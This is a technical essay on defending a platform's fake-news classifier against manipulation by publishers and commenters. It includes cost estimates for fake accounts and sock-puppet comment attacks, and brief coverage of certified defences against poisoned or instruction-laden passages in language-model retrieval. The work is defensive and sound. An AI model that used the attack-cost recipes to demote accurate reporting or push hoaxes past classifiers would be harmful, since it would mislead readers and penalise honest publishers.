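| Changing what the finished classifier reads | Article text | Comments and reports |
| Changing the training data | Past articles | Past comments and reports |
| Choosing the labels in the training data | Only by misleading reviewers | Directly, if the platform uses reports as labels |
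| Querying the classifier | Posts articles and checks for labels | Adds comments and checks whether labels change |
| Changing the model's parameters | No | No |
| Changing the source code | Only through outside software that the platform uses | Only through outside software that the platform uses |

The two columns are nearly the same. In NIST's typical decision-time attack, one attacker alters a single input, such as an image or a road sign. A news article with comments has many writers, and the list of capabilities doesn't distinguish who controls which part, or for how long. It also leaves out what happens to the person whose article gets the wrong label, so a platform needs more specific questions.

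NIST classifies attackers' knowledge using the same white-box, grey-box and black-box categories as most attack studies, but its white-box attacker also knows the training data and any defences. Few commenters know that much. NIST studies such attackers mainly to test a system against the worst case, which bears on Shostack's last question. Researchers have repeatedly published defences that worked against weak attacks and failed against stronger ones, so a platform should have its own staff attack the classifier with full knowledge of how it works.

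### A hypothetical platform

Suppose a platform labels news articles under these rules:

- The classifier scores an article's text on publication. It then rescores the article every hour for two days, adding the comments and reports that have arrived.
- If the score passes a threshold, the platform immediately labels the article "probably false" and shows it to fewer people. Nobody checks it first.
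- A publisher who gets three labels in 90 days loses a month of advertising income.
- Publishers can edit their articles but can't delete readers' comments.
- Anyone with an account can comment and report. Everyone can see the comments and labels, but only the platform sees the reports.
- After two days, the result stands unless the publisher appeals.

This design is riskier than Facebook's in 2018, which sent suspected posts to fact-checkers, but it makes the consequences of an attack easy to follow. The two test cases are a hoax Page that falsely announces an actor's death and a newspaper that accurately reports one.

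### Eight questions and two sets of answers

| Question | Publisher | Outside commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision is at stake, and who suffers from an error? | The label on their own article. If a hoax passes, readers and the actor suffer | The label on someone else's article. If an accurate report gets a label, the newspaper and its readers suffer |
| Who can write to which input, and until when? | The text, before publication and in later edits | Comments and reports, from publication until the last scoring |
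| What can the attacker know and observe? | The label, the platform's explanation and their own traffic | The label and the comments, on any article |
| What does a unit of influence cost? | Cents for a rewrite, plus the risk to the publisher's account | Cents for an account and a comment |
| Which direction does the attacker want? | Almost always promotion | Promotion or demotion |
| What trace remains? | The publisher's name and the edit history | Public comments, and records of reports and devices that only the platform sees |
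| Whom does the platform penalise? | The publisher, if the attack fails | The newspaper, if a demotion attack succeeds; the commenter's account, if the platform notices |
| Who can appeal? | The publisher, honest or not | The newspaper, against the label; the commenter, at most against losing an account |

The answers for an author and a commenter differ most on timing, who bears the penalty and who can appeal. The cost of an attack also differs, but that depends more on the value of each account than on whether the attacker is an author or a commenter.

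### Who moves first

The publisher acts first and chooses when to publish. A commenter has to wait for the article, but can then write for that exact text. Le and colleagues point out that commenters also benefit because readers accept slang and poor spelling in comments. A hostile commenter therefore only has to sound like a person typing, and doesn't have to imitate a news article as a hoax publisher does.

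Because scoring is hourly, a commenter can act early or late. In the averaging example, the report gets a label if hostile comments number more than a third of the neutral ones. If the newspaper's report has five neutral comments after an hour, two hostile ones are enough, but the label disappears once a sixth neutral comment arrives. If it has 50 neutral comments just before the last scoring, the commenter needs 17 hostile ones, but the label stays.

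The early attack is more effective than it looks because the label keeps readers away. Suppose neutral comments arrive every 12 minutes, and the label cuts the article's views by 80%, roughly the reduction Facebook reported for posts rated false. The sixth comment then takes an average of an hour to arrive instead of 12 minutes, during the period when news normally gets most of its readers. If the attacker adds one hostile comment in that hour, the label stays until there are nine neutral comments.

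A publisher can also edit the article after readers have commented on a harmless version, whereas a commenter cannot change what earlier commenters were responding to.

### What each attacker can see

The publisher gets better feedback than an outsider. If the platform reduced an article's reach without labelling it, the publisher could notice the drop in traffic, but an outsider would see nothing. In the European Union, the publisher would also receive a reason for the decision.

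The platform's labels are public, so a commenter can check after each scoring whether an attack has worked. Hourly scoring over two days allows 48 checks per article. Each check shows only whether the score is above the threshold, and honest comments arriving in the same hour make it hard to tell what changed the result. But a commenter can observe thousands of other people's articles at no risk, while a publisher who tests hoaxes under their own name accumulates labels.

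Either attacker can get around these limits by opening a new publisher account. An outsider could post an article that nobody else reads and watch how comments from their own accounts affect it. The results would be less noisy than on a busy article, although the platform might notice an article whose only readers are accounts that never appear elsewhere. A threat model that assumes commenters can't also publish would miss this test.

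### Penalties and appeals

When the platform catches a publisher disguising a hoax, it penalises the party responsible, but when a commenter gets a newspaper's accurate report labelled, the penalty falls on the newspaper. The newspaper loses readers at once, and a third label costs it a month of advertising income. If the platform later identifies the hostile account, the commenter loses only that account.

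Appeals correct wrongful labels but not missed hoaxes. A wrongly labeled newspaper has a reason to appeal and the right to do so. When a hoax passes, only its publisher has the right to appeal, and the publisher benefits from the mistake. The readers who believed the hoax don't know anything went wrong, and the actor may have no standing in the platform's process.

Reports are the closest thing readers have to an appeal against a missed hoax. If the platform stopped using them because people abuse them, it would protect newspapers from demotion attacks, but readers would lose a way to challenge a successful promotion attack. The platform could instead treat reports as a reason to review an item again, without adding them to its score.

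*Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* assumes that attackers can add shares but not remove them, because a platform's database may keep a record of a share after a user deletes it. These records help an investigator, but if a classifier keeps counting the deleted shares, the attacker can still influence its results.

Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) found a similar problem with deleted accounts. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, published by a NATO-affiliated research centre, they bought fake engagement on seven platforms between September and November 2025 and tracked what happened to it. The Russian network VKontakte had removed 96% of the fake accounts after five weeks, but 70% of the fake engagement remained after four weeks. If the hypothetical platform removed every hostile commenter in the fifth week, the newspaper's label would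 remain, because the platform stopped scoring the article after two days.

The newspaper could report the hostile accounts to the platform itself, but that might not help much. Five days after Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of the fake accounts, no platform had removed more than a quarter of them, and X had removed 2.5%.

### What fake accounts cost

Most platforms send a code to a phone number before they open an account. Vendors with large stocks of SIM cards receive these codes for customers. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what they charge for more than 500 websites and apps. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, one verification cost an average of $0.10 for X and Instagram and $0.11 for TikTok in the year to July 2025. The Jerusalem Post quoted Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the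 study, as calling the costs "absolutely trivial".

Prices depend heavily on the phone number's country. A verification cost an average across platforms of $0.10 in Britain and $0.26 in the United States, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers need photo identification.

The list price understates the cost of a working account, because some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large provider and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM, since platforms can often recognise virtual numbers. A verified account starts without followers or a posting history, so it would have little influence on a classifier that uses those.

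### An illustrative attack on an accurate report

The following estimate covers a commenter who wants the newspaper's report to carry a label when scoring ends. It rests on these assumptions:

- **Comments needed:** the classifier follows the averaging example, so hostile comments must exceed a third of the neutral ones.
- **Accounts needed:** the platform counts one comment per account.
- **Verification:** each attempt costs $0.10, the average for X.
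- **Writing:** each comment costs 1.3 cents, which is what Wu and colleagues' system spent on a successful false passage for a fact-checker.
- **Low estimate:** 90% of verifications work, and the platform removes no accounts in time.
- **High estimate:** 21% of verifications work, the attacker pays for the failures, and the platform removes half of the accounts and their comments before the last scoring.
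- **Everything else is free:** this includes the attacker's time and any software for hiding the connection between accounts.

| Neutral comments | Hostile comments needed | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 | $2 | $17 |
| 500 | 167 | $21 | $163 |
| 5,000 | 1,667 | $207 | $1,631 |

For the high estimate in the first row, the attacker needs 34 accounts so that 17 survive. At a success rate of 21%, that takes 162 attempts, which cost $16.20. The comments add $0.44.

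The weakest assumption is that everything else is free. An hour of someone's time could cost more than all the accounts in the first row, and 1,667 coordinated comments would be much harder to hide than 17. The removal rate is a guess based on Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues' finding that platforms removed 50.4% of fake accounts on average. Those removals took up to five weeks, so a platform might remove far fewer in two days.

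Removing accounts faster raises the price of an attack slowly at first. Removing half of the accounts doubles the number the attacker needs, and removing 90% multiplies it by ten. Under the other assumptions of the high estimate, the platform would have to remove about 92% of the accounts within two days to make the smallest attack cost more than $100. X, which did best among the large Western platforms, removed 82% within five weeks.

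Location has a larger effect. If the platform served only Japan and accepted only Japanese phone numbers, the smallest attack would cost between $94 and $799 at the average Japanese price. A global platform couldn't do this without excluding most of its honest readers.

An attacker can also buy comments instead of accounts. In one part of their experiment, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid €121 and received 17,442 fake comments on advertisements, or less than one euro cent each. After three days, Instagram had more than three times as many comments as they had ordered, X had about a quarter of the number ordered, and TikTok had none, so the average price is a poor guide to the price on any one platform. The researchers counted the comments but did not test whether they would sway a classifier, and generic praise or spam might not.

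### X's removal of 42,000 reply accounts

In July 2026, X said that it had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply to people automatically. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (2026) collected the posts in which Nikita Bier, X's head of product, described the operation. The accounts' operators could verify 42,000 replacements for $4,200, at $0.10 per account and ignoring failed attempts.

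Suspending 42,000 accounts is a small step by X's own standards. Social Media Today's *X eliminates thousands of accounts in new bot purge* reports Bier saying that X was suspending 208 bot accounts a minute in April. At that rate, 42,000 suspensions would take less than three and a half hours. In Straight Arrow's *Bots took over the internet*, Filippo Menczer, who studies bots at Indiana University, said the removal was probably "a tiny drop in the ocean" and recalled that Twitter used to suspend more accounts than that every week.

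X did not explain how it identified the accounts, so outsiders can't tell how many belonged to real people or how many similar accounts it missed. According to Bier, most were trying to attract followers and then paid promotion deals from AI companies. They weren't trying to change a classifier's decision. The case shows that people run automated replies on a large scale, and that an attacker could use the same methods against a comment-aware classifier.

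Bier also described a spammer who had changed methods 40 times in six months, or once every four or five days, each time after X blocked the previous method. Bier put X's response time at 12 to 18 hours, which he considered an improvement. On the hypothetical platform, hostile comments that survived for 12 to 18 hours would affect at least a dozen scorings, including those in the newspaper's most important hours.

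### What a publisher risks

Rewriting a hoax costs a publisher about as little as writing comments costs a commenter. The larger cost is what the publisher loses if the attempt fails:

expected cost = c + p × L

Here c is the price of the attempt, p is the probability of a penalty, and L is the loss from that penalty. Suppose the hoax Page already has two labels and earns $500 a month from advertising. If a rewritten hoax has a 40% chance of getting a label, the expected cost is 0.4 × $500, or $200, plus a few cents for the rewriting. Losing a new account costs a commenter about ten cents.

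A publisher with a new account also risks only about ten cents, although their articles start with no audience. A commenter who has used a respected account for ten years may have a lot to lose. How well a penalty deters someone therefore depends on the value of their account, and platforms can't assume that penalties will deter publishers in general or that they won't deter any commenters.

The penalty was meant to discourage hoaxes, but the same rule makes honest publishers attractive targets. If a newspaper earns $500 a month and already has two wrongful labels, an attacker who spends $17 can cost it $500, or about $29 for every dollar spent.

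### Sock puppets and hired commenters

An obvious objection is that the two columns describe overlapping groups of people. A publisher can comment through sock puppets or pay somebody else to comment. A hired commenter controls only the inputs in the right-hand column but has the same goals as the publisher.

The objection is correct, and the danger is greater than either column shows, because the two kinds of access reinforce each other. Suppose the hoax's text scores −0.5 in the averaging example, and it has four neutral comments and two disbelieving ones that score +2 each. The comments average 4/6, or 0.67. As before, the classifier doubles that average and adds the text's score. The total is 1.33 − 0.5, or 0.83, so it labels the hoax.

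| What the publisher does | Extra neutral comments needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only rewrites the text, lowering its score to −1 | None | Total of 0.33, so the label stays |
| Only uses sock puppets | 10 | Total of 0, so the hoax passes |
| Does both | 2 | Total of 0, so the hoax passes |

Rewriting alone doesn't get the hoax past the classifier, and comments alone need ten accounts, but a publisher who uses both can succeed with two. A platform that tested each method separately would miss this. Most experiments on comments, including the one by Tong and colleagues, keep the article fixed, so their results don't show what a publisher could do with both.

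The distinction between author and commenter is still useful when sock puppets are involved. Whoever is behind the accounts, someone who only comments can't edit the newspaper's article, and the newspaper suffers the penalty.

### Followers who comment when asked

A publisher with a large audience can ask followers to defend an article instead of using fake accounts. The Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra, for example, asked its subscribers to vote against a Community Note. Each follower is a real person with their own phone, so searching for shared devices won't detect them. Some may sincerely agree with the publisher, while others comment without reading the article.

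Honest crowds can produce the same pattern. If a hoax announces an actor's death, hundreds of fans may arrive from the same fan page within minutes to say he is alive. A system that looks for many accounts making the same claim at the same time would detect these fans too.

If most bursts of comments are honest, most of the bursts flagged by even a fairly accurate detector of coordination could be false alarms. Suppose 1,000 articles each get a sudden burst of comments, and attackers organised 50 of those bursts. A detector that catches 90% of the organised bursts and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones would flag 45 organised bursts and 95 honest ones, so about two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

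Real and fake activity can also occur on the same post. In August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, 200 of which posted content against AI data centres. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports, based on X's own investigation, that the operation amplified content from legitimate US citizens. If that is right, removing the fake accounts was reasonable, but penalising the posts they amplified would have punished people who had nothing to do with the operation.

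A platform can avoid part of this problem by deciding separately how to score an article and whether to penalise anyone. It can base the score on how much independent information the comments contain, without deciding whether the commenters are honest. If 200 fans repeat a claim from the same fan page, they add about as much evidence as one fan would, even if all of them are sincere. Comments from 200 people who each describe what they saw at the theatre are worth more. These cases are difficult to tell apart, since a language model can invent 200 different theatre visits, but a mistake affects only the weight of the comments. The platform should penalise someone only when it has evidence of deception, such as one person operating many accounts.

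### Whether to start from people or from inputs

A security team could begin its threat model by listing attackers, such as hoax publishers, rivals, activists and paid workers. *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* takes this approach, listing bots, cyborgs and paid workers. This makes the threat model more realistic, because different groups have different resources and goals.

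A threat model can instead start from what someone can change. Tong and colleagues do this by separating text the publisher controls from comments anyone can add. NIST's capabilities also describe kinds of access, regardless of who the attacker is.

Starting from inputs is better for a platform than starting from possible attackers. Its engineers built the system, so they can list every input before an attack. They can't list every possible attacker, and they may never learn who was behind a particular comment. An account's characteristics also don't reliably predict its effect. Against one graph-based detector, bots did nearly as well as paid workers at getting real celebrity news labelled fake.

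Engineers who analyze inputs may examine each one separately and miss attacks that combine them. To avoid this, they can list the combinations that one attacker could control. The hypothetical platform has three inputs (text, comments and reports), which form seven combinations, counting each input alone. A publisher with sock puppets can control all seven. An outsider can control only three: comments, reports, or both. An outsider who takes over the newspaper's account gains the other four.

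The platform can then test each combination in the direction that makes sense. Promotion requires seven tests, although those involving reports matter only if an obviously fake wave of reports can lower a score. Demotion requires three, plus four more if the platform wants to know what a stolen publisher account could do. Each test should measure how many accounts or edits it takes to change a label, how long the change lasts, and how many honest articles lose or gain a label under the proposed defence.

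Identities matter after classification, when the platform sets penalties and handles appeals. If 17 accounts call the newspaper's report a hoax, the platform can limit their influence on the classifier without knowing who runs them. But it should know whether the newspaper was involved with them before it takes away a month of the newspaper's income.

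## Limiting what outside inputs can change

In the averaging example, where comments have a weight of 2, two hostile comments scoring +2 each caused a newspaper's accurate report to be labelled fake, despite its text score of −1 and five neutral comments. Suppose instead that the article is a hoax with the same text score, and the two comments come from people who saw the actor on stage. The detector receives the same numbers and gives the same answer, so a formula using only these numbers can't ignore the two false comments without also ignoring the two truthful ones.

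A platform can therefore reduce the influence of outside inputs and accept that loss, or it can get information the detector lacks by waiting or using a human reviewer. Retraining on hostile comments, as in CogniDir, and giving more weight to people with good records can help, but neither sets a limit on what outsiders can change.

### Robust averages

A robust average is one that a few extreme values can't move far. One example is the median, which is the middle value when the comment scores are in order. Another is the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest scores before averaging the rest. The table shows how many hostile comments it takes to get the newspaper's report labelled fake.

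| How the detector combines comment scores | With 5 neutral comments | With 50 neutral comments |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 17 |
| Trimmed mean, without the top and bottom quarter (rounded down) | 4 | 31 |
| Median | 5 | 50 |
| Mean, with each comment's score capped at 1 | 6 | 51 |

With four hostile comments, the median is still 0 and the report's score stays at −1. A fifth moves the median to halfway between 0 and 2, and the score jumps to 1. The median gives no protection once attackers write half of the comments. It also doesn't protect an article without comments, where one hostile comment is enough under every rule in the table. A platform can reduce this weakness by including ten imaginary neutral comments in the mean, so that the first attacker needs four comments.

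Using the median also takes away the influence of a well-informed minority. Suppose ten people leave condolences below the false death notice, which score 0, and four people who know better leave comments that score +2. If the notice's text scores −1, the mean brings the total to 0.14 and the detector catches the hoax. The median is 0, so the total stays at −1 and the hoax passes. Comments improved dEFEND's accuracy, but a median could remove much of that benefit.

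*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to texts that a language model retrieves. The system forms every group of a fixed size from those texts and turns each group into a vector. It then looks for the vector with more than half of the others packed most closely around it, and gives the language model a weighted average of that group's texts. Groups without false texts quickly lose their majority as the number of false texts grows. With ten texts grouped in pairs, 28 of the 45 pairs contain no false text if two texts are false, but only 21 do if three are.

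On one question-answering collection, with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, the system answered 71% of questions correctly and the attack succeeded 1% of the time. Tan and colleagues also prove a limit on how far false texts can shift the combined vector. The limit doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same, since a small shift can change a borderline decision.

### Influence caps

An influence cap is a fixed limit on how far one kind of input can move a classifier's score. With a cap of 0.8 on comments, the averaging example becomes

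score = a + clip(w × mean comment score, −0.8, 0.8)

Here clip replaces anything above 0.8 with 0.8 and anything below −0.8 with −0.8. The newspaper's report starts with a score of −1, so hostile comments, however many there are, can raise the score only to −0.2, which is too low for the report to be labelled fake.

However, honest comments can no longer correct an article score that is wrong by more than 0.8. If the false death notice has a text score of −1, it passes even if a thousand readers object.

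A hoax publisher can exploit the cap. In the last section's example, a hoax rewritten to score −1 still got a label because of disbelieving comments. With the cap, its total is −0.2, so it avoids the label even without sock puppets. Capping comments reduces outsiders' influence, so the author's control of the text matters more.

Separate caps can also add up. If comments and reports can each add 0.8, an attacker who uses both can raise the newspaper's score from −1 to 0.6. The platform needs to cap the combined effect of everything that outsiders can write.

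A platform can set the cap using past articles whose correct labels it knows. A cap of 0.8 protects every accurate article with a text score of −0.8 or lower, but misses every hoax in that range. The cap can also differ by direction. For example, a platform that worries more about sock puppets praising hoaxes than about false accusations might let comments raise a score by up to 0.8 but lower it by only up to 0.3.

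In the averaging example, the comments are a separate term that the platform can cap. Many detectors, including dEFEND, combine text and comments in ways that leave no separate term. For these detectors, the platform can compute one score with the comments and one without, and cap the difference between them.

### A second score without outside inputs

A platform can also compare the two scores and act on the label if both lead to the same one. If they don't, it sends the article to a reviewer. The newspaper's report scores −1 without comments and 0.14 with them, so it goes to a reviewer. The hoax does too, since it has the same scores and no average or cap could separate it from the report. The reviewer can contact the actor's family to find out which article is true.

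X's population-sample filter makes this kind of comparison for Community Notes. According to Selvam and colleagues, X can also compare a note's scores with and without suspicious ratings.

The score without outside inputs has to be reasonably accurate, or the two scores will constantly disagree. *Leveraging Multi-Source Weak Social Supervision for Early Detection of Fake News* (2020) describes a way to improve it by training the detector on users' posts and comments as well as labeled articles. The trained detector needs only the text of a new article, so comments on that article can't affect its score. They can still affect later versions of the detector if the platform trains on them, so an attacker would have to switch from a decision-time attack to a training-time attack.

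The main drawback is that this takes reviewers' time, which attackers can waste on purpose. Two hostile accounts could cause a disagreement on every new article that has five or fewer neutral comments. The platform can respond by limiting how many reviews any one account can help trigger.

The comparison also fails when a publisher controls both scores. In the combined attack from the last section, the hoax's rewritten text scored −1, and two sock puppets brought the total down to 0. The hoax passes on both scores, so nobody reviews it.

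### Waiting before acting

A platform can also delay its decision until more honest readers have responded. Le and colleagues note that collecting more comments always trades off against detecting fake news early.

A platform can make its detector ignore comments until there is a minimum number of them. If the minimum is 20, an attacker needs six comments instead of two. But the attacker can also supply the missing comments. If the newspaper's report has five neutral comments, the attacker can reach the minimum immediately by adding 15 hostile ones, which cost about $2 by the last section's low estimate.

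A waiting period is harder to get around. Suppose the platform labels an article only after six hourly scores in a row are above the threshold, and the newspaper's report gets five neutral comments an hour. Two hostile comments are enough to push the first score above the threshold. By the sixth score, the report has 30 neutral comments, and the attacker needs 11 hostile ones. Waiting also prevents an early label from keeping away the readers whose comments would have removed it.

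X delays notes that have provisionally reached helpful status so that more people can rate them before they appear. Selvam and colleagues acknowledge that some defences slow the publication of useful notes.

The delay can let many more people see a hoax. Suppose an unlabelled hoax would get 10,000 views, half of them in the first six hours, and a label cuts later views by 80%. Labelling it immediately prevents 8,000 views, while labelling it after six hours prevents 4,000. A platform could shorten the delay when a false claim might cause immediate physical harm, but attackers would then have a reason to target accurate posts about the same subjects.

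### Letting outsiders request review but not removal

Under a review-only rule, comments and reports can send a post to a reviewer but can't remove it, label it or reduce its reach. Facebook's 2018 system came close to this rule.

The rule makes a false report much less harmful, but it requires staff. In the earlier example with a threshold of ten reports, people would have to check the nearly 10,000 posts that the platform would otherwise hide automatically. At 1,000 posts an hour, this would take about ten hours, and the harmful posts would stay visible until someone reached them.

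Some platforms will want exceptions for material such as suspected child sexual abuse, where leaving a real case online for hours is worse than briefly hiding a harmless post. Attackers can exploit even a narrow exception by choosing the report category that hides a post fastest, so a reviewer should check these cases first.

The rule should also apply to favourable inputs. If a hoax's text alone is suspicious enough for a review, a hundred approving comments shouldn't cancel that review. Otherwise the platform stops outsiders from demoting posts but still lets sock puppets promote them.

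### Proving that a label can't change

Certified robustness is a proof that inserting up to k inputs cannot change a classifier's label, whatever those inputs contain. The proof covers every attack within that limit, including ones nobody has thought of, while an ordinary test shows only that the attacks somebody tried didn't work.

One way to get such a proof is to divide the inputs into groups and take a majority vote. Suppose a platform assigns each commenter to one of nine groups, using a fixed calculation on the account's ID. The detector reads the article nine times, each time with a different group's comments, and the platform uses the majority answer as the label.

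A hostile account can affect only its own group, so it can change at most one vote. If the vote is seven "real" to two "fake", two hostile accounts can make it five to four at worst, and the label stays the same. Three might make it four to five, which would change the label. In general, the label is safe from k hostile accounts if the winner leads by more than 2k votes.

For the newspaper's report with five neutral comments, all nine groups vote "real", so four hostile accounts cannot change the label. With a plain mean, the label is safe from only one. On a report with 50 neutral comments, voting still guarantees safety from only four accounts, while the plain mean is safe from 16 hostile comments. Small groups are also easier to sway. If the 50 comments were spread as evenly as possible, an attacker who could choose each account's group would need 11 hostile comments to change the label,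 compared with 17 under the plain mean. Voting is therefore most useful for complicated detectors, whose limits nobody can calculate directly.

More groups allow a stronger guarantee. With 101 groups, 50 accounts cannot overturn a unanimous vote. But if only five people have commented, at least 96 groups have no comments and vote on the text alone. Honest comments then have almost no effect, just as under a tight influence cap.

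### What certified defences have achieved

The closest published result for texts comes from Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. They had a language model answer 100 multiple-choice questions about the news, using ten passages from Google Search for each. The defended system gets an answer from each passage separately and picks the one with the most votes. An inserted passage can add one vote and push one genuine passage out of the ten, but it can't change how the model reads the others. An answer is safe from one malicious passage if it leads by more than one vote among the nine genuine passages that remain.

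With Llama 2, the defended system was guaranteed to answer 69% of the multiple-choice questions correctly whatever the malicious passage contained, including hidden instructions and false evidence. For questions that required a short written answer, the guarantee covered only 31% to 34% on the same news collection. The multiple-choice result is more relevant to content classifiers because they choose from a short list of labels.

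*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) applies voting to graphs, such as records of who shared which post. It divides the links into groups and uses a graph neural network to classify each point once per group, counting each result as a vote. One version keeps all of an account's outgoing links in the same group, so a fake account can change at most one vote even if it shares thousands of posts. On the graphs tested, about 70% of points provably kept the correct label after 200 arbitrary changes.

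The defences cost little accuracy in these tests, at least when nobody was attacking:

| Test | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice news questions, Llama 2 | 79% | 78% |
| PubMed, a graph of research papers | 86% | 81% to 82% |
| Amazon2M, a graph of products | 72% | 68% |

These defences need more computing time. The text defence took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as the undefended system. On Amazon2M, where Li and Wang used 80 groups, classifying the test data took 107 seconds instead of 1.1.

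None of these tests involved a platform's moderation decisions, and the guarantees have limits that matter for moderation. Xiang and colleagues assume that useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones, and in one test their guarantee fell to zero when five of the ten passages were malicious. The Fact2Fiction attack exceeded that share on one fact-checker. The graph guarantee applies to a trained classifier and may fail if someone poisoned the training data.

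If each change requires a new account, an attacker can also exceed a guarantee against 200 changes for about $22, using the last section's low estimate. A platform should judge a guarantee against k changes by the cost of k accounts, including the cost of any history they need before the classifier gives their input weight.

Guarantees can also cover many items together. Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, reason that one attacker must use the same limited set of fake points against every target. On a graph called Citeseer, with fake points equal to 5% of the graph, they could guarantee 81.2% of the labels when they considered all targets together, but none when they considered each target separately. A collective guarantee would help a platform estimate the worst damage from one campaign, but it wouldn't assure any particular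 newspaper that its own label is safe.

### Testing a defended system

A proof covers only the attacks it describes, so the platform also has to test the whole system. It can first attack each input separately, using a fixed number of accounts and edits, to find the weak ones. It can then test the combinations described in the last section, since a cap on comments may fail once someone also rewrites the article.

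Tests of a defence should use an attacker who knows about it and tries to get around it. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) designed new attacks for seven published defences. All seven were less robust than earlier tests had suggested, and some did worse than an undefended model. The study also recommends keeping the altered graphs from such attacks as a first test for new defences. A platform can likewise keep the comments and reports used in past attacks, but passing tests based only on old attacks is weak evidence that a defence is robust.

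Each design in this section calls for a different adaptation:

| Defence | What the attacker should try |
|---|---|
| Median | Comment first, or write half of the comments |
| Influence cap | Add reports or shares, or rewrite the text |
| Second score | Cause enough disagreements to overload reviewers |
| Waiting period | Add comments steadily until it ends |
| Review-only rule | Report many harmless posts, or misuse an urgent category |
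| Partition and vote | Create accounts until enough of them fall into different groups |

Testers should report promotion and demotion separately. Suppose a test attacks 1,000 accurate articles and 100 hoaxes that the classifier had labelled correctly. It gets 20 of the accurate articles labelled fake and 60 of the hoaxes labelled real. The combined success rate is only 7%, even though the attack worked on 60% of the hoaxes.

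The platform also needs to know how many labels would have changed without an attack. Otherwise it can mistake ordinary errors for successful attacks, as may have happened in the tests by Tong and colleagues. A language model may give different answers to the same input, so the tester should run the unaltered articles twice and count the changes. Adding the same number of harmless comments to each article also helps, because a classifier may react to any new comment, whatever its content.

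Small tests can make a classifier look safer than it is. If an attack fails on all 100 articles in a test, its true success rate could still be about 3%. If attackers targeted every article on a platform that classifies a million, that rate would produce about 30,000 wrong labels.

Finally, the platform has to measure how the defence affects honest users when nobody is attacking. It should count the hoaxes that honest comments can no longer expose, the accurate posts that wait for review and the sincere reports that no longer have an effect. It should also compare these numbers across languages and between new and old accounts, because an average can hide a large loss for a small group.

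A cap on how much outside inputs can change a classifier's output can do more harm than good, even when it blocks most attacks. Suppose a platform handles 100,000 accurate articles and 2,000 hoaxes a year, and attackers target 1% of the accurate articles. If 12% of these attacks cause a wrongful label without the cap and 1% do with it, the cap prevents 110 wrongful labels. But if it also makes the classifier miss an additional 15% of the hoaxes, 300 more get through. These hoaxes would get through even if nobody attacked, so a test that measured only attack success would not count them and would make the cap look like a clear improvement.
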